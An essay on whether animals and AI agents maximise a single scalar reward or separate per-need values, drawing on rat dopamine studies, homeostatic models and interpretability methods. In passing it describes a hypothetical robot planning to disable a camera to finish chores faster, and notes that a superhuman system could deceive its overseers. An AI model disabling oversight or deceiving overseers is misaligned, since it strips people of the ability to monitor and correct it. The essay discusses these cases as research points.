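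On the first trial after such a meal, the dopamine response to the cue was lower than in the previous session. It fell by a similar amount for both rewards, so a general loss of appetite could explain the drop. A few seconds later, after the lever had come out but before the reward arrived, dopamine was lower specifically when the rat was waiting for the reward it had just filled up on. Responses to the cues themselves also differed between the two rewards within the first fifth of the session. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that the cue responses updated mainly through experience in the new state, although some dopamine signals changed without that experience.

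Millidge and colleagues reproduce the specific effect by giving the devalued reward a lower weight, which they fit to the dopamine data. Their simulated rat has separate values for pellets and sucrose, although both supply energy. A rat with a single value for energy could not have lost interest in only one of them, so to explain this experiment, the separate values must correspond to foods rather than bodily needs.

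This test is less demanding than the salt experiment. Rats have been full before, and these rats had just spent an hour learning what one of the rewards was like as they filled up. A planner could have used that recent memory without working out what an outcome is worth in an unfamiliar state.

In the next session, when the rats were hungry again, their dopamine responses to the cues returned to their original level on the first trial. A single cached value that ignored hunger would have stayed low until the rats relearned it. Need weights would restore the old response at once, but so would a table with separate entries for "hungry" and "full".

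### Caching and scalar reward

None of this rules out a single scalar reward. Suppose a planner has learned that the salt lever brings 2 units of sodium, and can compute its reward as the fall in its squared need. At its set point, it expects a reward of 0² − 2² = −4 and avoids the lever. When it is 5 units short of sodium, it expects 5² − 3² = 16 and approaches the lever. It maximises the same scalar reward in both states and doesn't need to taste the salt again. Dayan and Berridge's own equations for planning use a single utility that depends on the situation and the motivational state. The salt experiment counts only against scalar values that an animal caches and must relearn at each new level of need.

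Millidge and colleagues write that homeostatic models need new experience of reward whenever motivation changes. That is true of the versions that cache one overall value, but Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version that can avoid the problem if it knows how reward depends on the internal state.

That condition is hard to meet because reinforcement learning agents usually receive rewards without access to the function that produces them. A rat that had only received −4 from salt could not work out that salt would be worth 16 after depletion. It must inherit at least part of the function, or a general rule for calculating it. Reward Bases requires much the same inherited knowledge to set its salt weight, so neither account is clearly simpler in this respect.

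A defender of the vector account might reply that a planner with this knowledge stores an outcome vector. The reward function returns a single number, but it takes an outcome as input along with an internal state. To use it, the planner must therefore remember what the lever delivers, which is 2 units of sodium and no sugar. That memory is an outcome vector, or at least something the rat can use to work one out, such as a taste.

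Any learner that passes the test has to keep this kind of information. If a salty lever and a bitter one were both worth −4 during training, a depleted rat couldn't tell from those values alone which lever to approach and which to avoid.

The vector account is therefore right that the rat must remember more than how good or bad each lever was. But this doesn't show that the rat learns a separate long-run value for each need, each with its own prediction error. A planner can store one fact, that salt follows the lever, and calculate a single value when it needs one. Such a memory is compatible with the scalar account, which is a claim about what the animal maximises. The salt experiment contradicts the further claim that an animal remembers outcomes only as amounts of reward.

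## What the single number leaves out

If we find that a rat remembers tastes or counts its meals, we can add that information to the state and keep the single reward. An account that we can adjust this easily to fit new evidence may be impossible to refute only because it predicts nothing.

### The charge of triviality

We can make any rule optimal by rewarding an agent for following it. Skalse and Abate extend this to sets of policies. Suppose we label at least one action in each state as acceptable, and give a reward of 0 for acceptable actions and −1 for all others. The optimal policies are then exactly the ones that take only acceptable actions. To make one deterministic policy the only optimal one, we label only the action it takes in each state as acceptable. They write that the problem is "rather trivial" if expressing a task only means making some policy optimal.

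If the state includes a rat's whole history, any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some scalar reward. This includes strictly alternating between eating and drinking, where the next action depends on the last one, and even starving beside available food. Random behaviour is a partial exception. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the *only* optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock. But a reward can make the mixture one of many optimal policies, so a rat that chose at random wouldn't refute the scalar-reward account either.

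The claim that the rat maximises a scalar reward therefore predicts nothing until we restrict the state variables and the shape of the reward. An unrestricted vector account also predicts nothing. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector with one component, so any behaviour that fits some scalar reward also fits some vector reward.

Homeostatic models restrict both the internal state and the reward. The state consists of variables that physiologists can measure, such as blood glucose, and the reward is the fall in a function that is lowest at the set point. For example, if the function is the square of a rat's food deficit d, and a pellet lowers the deficit by 1, the reward for a pellet is 2d − 1. If the number of times the rat will press a lever for a pellet is proportional to this reward, a rat that presses 50 times at a deficit of 3 should press 90 times at a deficit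 of 5 and 10 times at a deficit of 1, whereas an unrestricted scalar reward would fit any three numbers.

Homeostatic models can have differently shaped rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives Keramati and Gutkin's reward from a general method for turning goals about running totals into ordinary rewards. The method also handles a variant that penalises deviations in only one direction. If only deficits count, another pellet is worth 0 to a full rat instead of −1. An experimenter could distinguish the two versions by testing whether full rats will work to avoid food or are indifferent to it.

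### Which need did the reward come from?

If drive is the sum of the squared needs, a pellet earns a reward of 5 when the rat is 3 units short of food and 2 short of water, and a sip earns the same reward when the shortages are reversed. Drive falls from 13 to 8 both times, so you couldn't tell even from a complete record of drive and reward whether the rat ate or drank.

The full model still contains this information because its state includes both deficits. The information is lost only to something that receives the number alone, such as a cached value or a scientist looking at a graph of reward over time. Vamplew and colleagues complain that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward for "survival" doesn't explain how that reward works or help anyone build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. That criticism is fair when a reward is defined only by its name, but it is weaker against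 drive reduction, which specifies what the reward depends on.

Even if we know the full state, we can't always divide a reward between needs. Suppose the rat eats a pellet and takes a sip, and its total drive is the straight-line distance from its set point. The combined reward is √13 − √5, or about 1.37. The pellet contributes 0.78 if the rat eats first and 0.93 if it drinks first, and neither answer is more correct. If drive is the squared distance instead, the pellet contributes 5 and the sip 3 in either order.

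### Predicting what an intervention will do

Suppose the rat is 3 units short of both food and water. A light predicts a pellet, and a tone predicts a sip of water. Ignoring discounting, each cue is worth 5. The rat then drinks 3 units of water. The light is still worth 5, but the tone is now worth −1, because another sip would take the rat past its set point. The two 5s are not enough to predict this change, because we need to know either what each cue leads to or what the cues are worth at every combination of needs.

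Stimulating hunger neurons raises a further difficulty because it changes the brain's hunger signal without changing the body's energy level. Suppose stimulation holds a full rat's hunger signal at a food deficit of 6, however much the rat eats. If the brain computes reward from the effect it expects a pellet to have, the pellet is worth 6² − 5² = 11. If it uses the actual fall in the hunger signal, the pellet is worth 0. If it somehow uses the body's true energy level, the pellet is worth −1.

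All three models have one scalar reward and the same drive function, but they predict very different behaviour. In the mouse experiment described earlier, stimulation increased the dopamine response to a food cue, which counts against the third model. Prolonged stimulation could help distinguish the other two. If reward depends on the measured fall in hunger, the animal should gradually lose interest in pellets that never make it less hungry.

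A model that matches an animal's choices may not tell us whether the animal stores separate values. Suppose we find that a path is worth 3 to a rat when its food and water weights are both 1, and 5 when we double the food weight. If the rat stores fixed food and water values, they must satisfy V_f + V_w = 3 and 2V_f + V_w = 5, so V_f is 2 and V_w is 1. But the rat could instead have learned one overall value for each state of need, and simply stored 3 and 5. If it has had enough experience in both states, we can't tell which it did from its choices in those states. We would have to test it in a state it has never experienced, measure how fast it learns, or record from its neurons.

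### Explaining and adjusting artificial agents

Engineers can read an artificial agent's stored values directly, so it matters to them in practice whether those values are separate. According to Vamplew and colleagues, an agent with a single objective can explain an action only by reporting the state it perceived and stating that the action maximised its reward. An agent with several objectives can also report how it traded them off and what it would have done under a different trade-off.

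They argue that separate objectives also make agents easier to adjust. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, they have to redefine the reward and the car has to relearn. A car that has already learned good policies for many trade-offs can immediately switch to one that suits the new price.

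Vamplew and colleagues would build such adjustments into a "review-and-adjust cycle". The agent learns policies for a range of possible preferences, and an overseer selects one. After the agent acts, a reviewer examines the results and the agent's explanation, and can change the preferences or add an objective. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that this might not keep a superhuman system under control, because such a system could deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow.

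In a related blog post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a planner with a scalar reward could keep its model of the world when the reward changes, but they expect it to need many observations of the new reward to adapt. As with the salt lever, it would need these only if it had to learn the reward function from experience, and engineers can give it the new function instead. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that learning with several objectives generally takes more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

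Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests a method that needs less computation in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). As in Reward Bases, the agent learns a separate value for each component of its reward and adds the values up when it chooses. The part of the agent that suggests options still learns from the total. Byrnes notes that none of this changes the agent's behaviour, but it lets the designers see which components a plan's value comes from and stop counting a component they no longer want. He guesses that having 20 value outputs instead of one would add only a few per cent to the computation.

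Suppose a household robot gets rewards for following instructions and for praise. It values plan A at 5 for instructions and 1 for praise, and plan B at 2 for instructions and 5 for praise. The totals are 6 and 7, so it chooses B. Its designers can see that the robot prefers B for the praise, and if they set the weight on praise to zero, it switches to A immediately. A robot that had cached only the totals would keep preferring B until it had learned from the new reward.

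The part of the agent that suggests options takes longer to change. Byrnes compares this to a person who suddenly stops caring about being admired. With separate values, they would still think of telling a joke, but the idea wouldn't appeal to them. They might sometimes tell one anyway, out of habit.

Byrnes calls the proposal brainstorming and hopes only that it would help a little, but he overstates one benefit when he writes that the agent would immediately calculate values as if the unwanted component had never existed. The other values still reflect behaviour that the component helped to shape, just as the path had a water value of 0 because the hungry rat habitually took the food at the fork.

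Separate values also show what a plan is for, but not how the plan would achieve it. If the robot planned to disable a camera so that it could finish its chores sooner, the plan's value would appear under "instructions", as would the value of any honest way of doing the chores.

### Logging the components

Designers can find out where an agent's values come from even if they train it on a single summed reward. They can record the components of that reward and estimate how much of each the agent's policy will earn. If the total reward is a weighted sum of the components, the weighted estimates add up to the agent's overall value, as in Reward Bases. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentions something similar in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It had extra prediction outputs that its developers used mostly for diagnosis.

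Researchers have developed several methods of this kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that compares two actions by their values for each type of reward, for example four types that affect how fast a robot should move. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also breaks the values down by time, to show when a policy will collect each component. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the code of the scalar reward function that trained an agent as a list of named components.

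These methods weaken the case for using vector rewards to explain an agent's choices, at least when the total is a sum. When it is not, as with straight-line distance, a log would attribute either 0.78 or 0.93 to the pellet, depending on the order of events. The methods do less to weaken the case for using vector rewards to adjust an agent's behavior. A log can show that an agent chose a plan for the praise, but the agent will keep choosing such plans until someone retrains it or makes it use the separate estimates.

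Recent experiments provide only indirect evidence on either benefit. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares two ways of training a system that interprets searches on the gaming platform Roblox. One version learned mainly from a single reward for the final search results, while the other also received rewards for the intermediate steps. The first version scored higher on the search reward, but the second ranked the results better. According to the paper, this is because a single signal can't show which step caused a good or bad result.

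The second version still combined its rewards into one total for training, so the experiment shows the benefit of a more detailed scalar reward, even though it looks like evidence for the vector account. It doesn't test whether separate values make a system easier to explain or adjust.

Separate values also don't ensure that the designers chose the right objectives. If they never gave the robot an objective for privacy, there is no privacy value to inspect or increase. Vamplew and colleagues recommend repeated review partly because they don't expect people to specify the objectives correctly on the first attempt. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes identifying the relevant objectives part of the system's task. It proposes studying failures such as flattery and excessive refusal as evidence of how a system resolves conflicts between objectives. It treats a scalar objective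 as a useful approximation in some settings, but argues that in others the objectives can't be reduced to a scalar.

### Set points without vectors

Arguments for vector rewards often include a second safety claim, that agents should have limits on how much of anything they want. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent becoming highly intelligent because it earned +1 for every round pebble it collected. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble agent has only one objective, and that objective has no limit. These are separate problems, because a reward that stopped after 100 pebbles would still be a scalar.

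Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has made the most detailed case for limits. His *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024) describes simulated environments for testing AI agents. In some, an agent loses points for having too much food or water as well as too little. Pihlakas argues that such limits give agents less reason to take extreme actions, and that in biology an excess is usually harmful even for the need it was supposed to meet.

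Set points don't depend on separate rewards, however. Suppose a rat that is 3 units short of food has to eat either 100 pellets or none:

| | No set point | Set point |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | Total food and water received: +100 | Fall in the sum of squared deficits: −9,400 |
| Separate rewards | Food received: +100; water received: 0 | Fall in squared food deficit: −9,400; fall in squared water deficit: 0 |

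The rat should refuse the pellets in both cells on the right and accept them in both cells on the left, as long as it gives food a positive weight. Its choice depends on the set point, not the number of rewards. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) similarly gives an artificial agent a single deficit score equal to half the squared distance from its set point, which would be 6.5 for our rat. The agent uses the score to regulate its learning, for example by learning faster when a variable called stress is too high.

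Pihlakas's own environments also show that an agent can have separate objectives without set points. In one, the agent must keep its food and water within limits while collecting gold and silver coins, which are separate objectives with no upper limit. Pihlakas warns that a potentially infinite score for coins shouldn't outweigh the agent's basic needs. If an agent's reward were its number of coins minus its squared food deficit, it would accept a deficit of up to 31 units to gain 1,000 coins. If the reward used the square root of the number of coins instead, the agent would accept a deficit of at most 5. Diminishing returns, which Pihlakas recommends for such goods, therefore greatly reduce the problem, and they work within a single scalar reward.

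*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that changing a sign turns minimising into maximising, but that minimising a deviation from a set point suggests a definite end point, while maximising suggests an open-ended search. It cites Harry Klopf, who argued in 1982 that theories based on minimising deviations were too limited to explain intelligence.

A set point also limits only the variable it applies to. An agent that wants exactly enough food may still do a great deal to make sure it gets it. If a larger store cuts the risk of a 3-unit shortage from 1% to 0.1%, the expected squared deficit falls by 0.081, and a still larger store lowers it a little more. Unless storing food has a drawback, the agent never has a reason to stop. The scrub-jays that kept caching food they never recovered show that an animal with a limited appetite can still hoard.

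Giving an agent a set point doesn't guarantee that it will keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep simulated quantities near their targets for 100 steps. Feedback after each step correctly penalised both too little and too much. Both models usually managed one quantity well. With two independent quantities, they often began well, then kept increasing one far beyond its target and neglected the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units of the second quantity by step 99, when that quantity was already more than 10,000 units above its target.

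Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may revert to maximising one thing without limit, perhaps because their developers trained them on simple weighted sums. They also suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier answers. The second explanation fits this run well, because the model's additions rose mostly in steps of five (15, 20, 25 and so on), as if it were continuing a number pattern. The feedback appeared only in the models' instructions and was not used to train them, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent trained on a homeostatic reward would behave.
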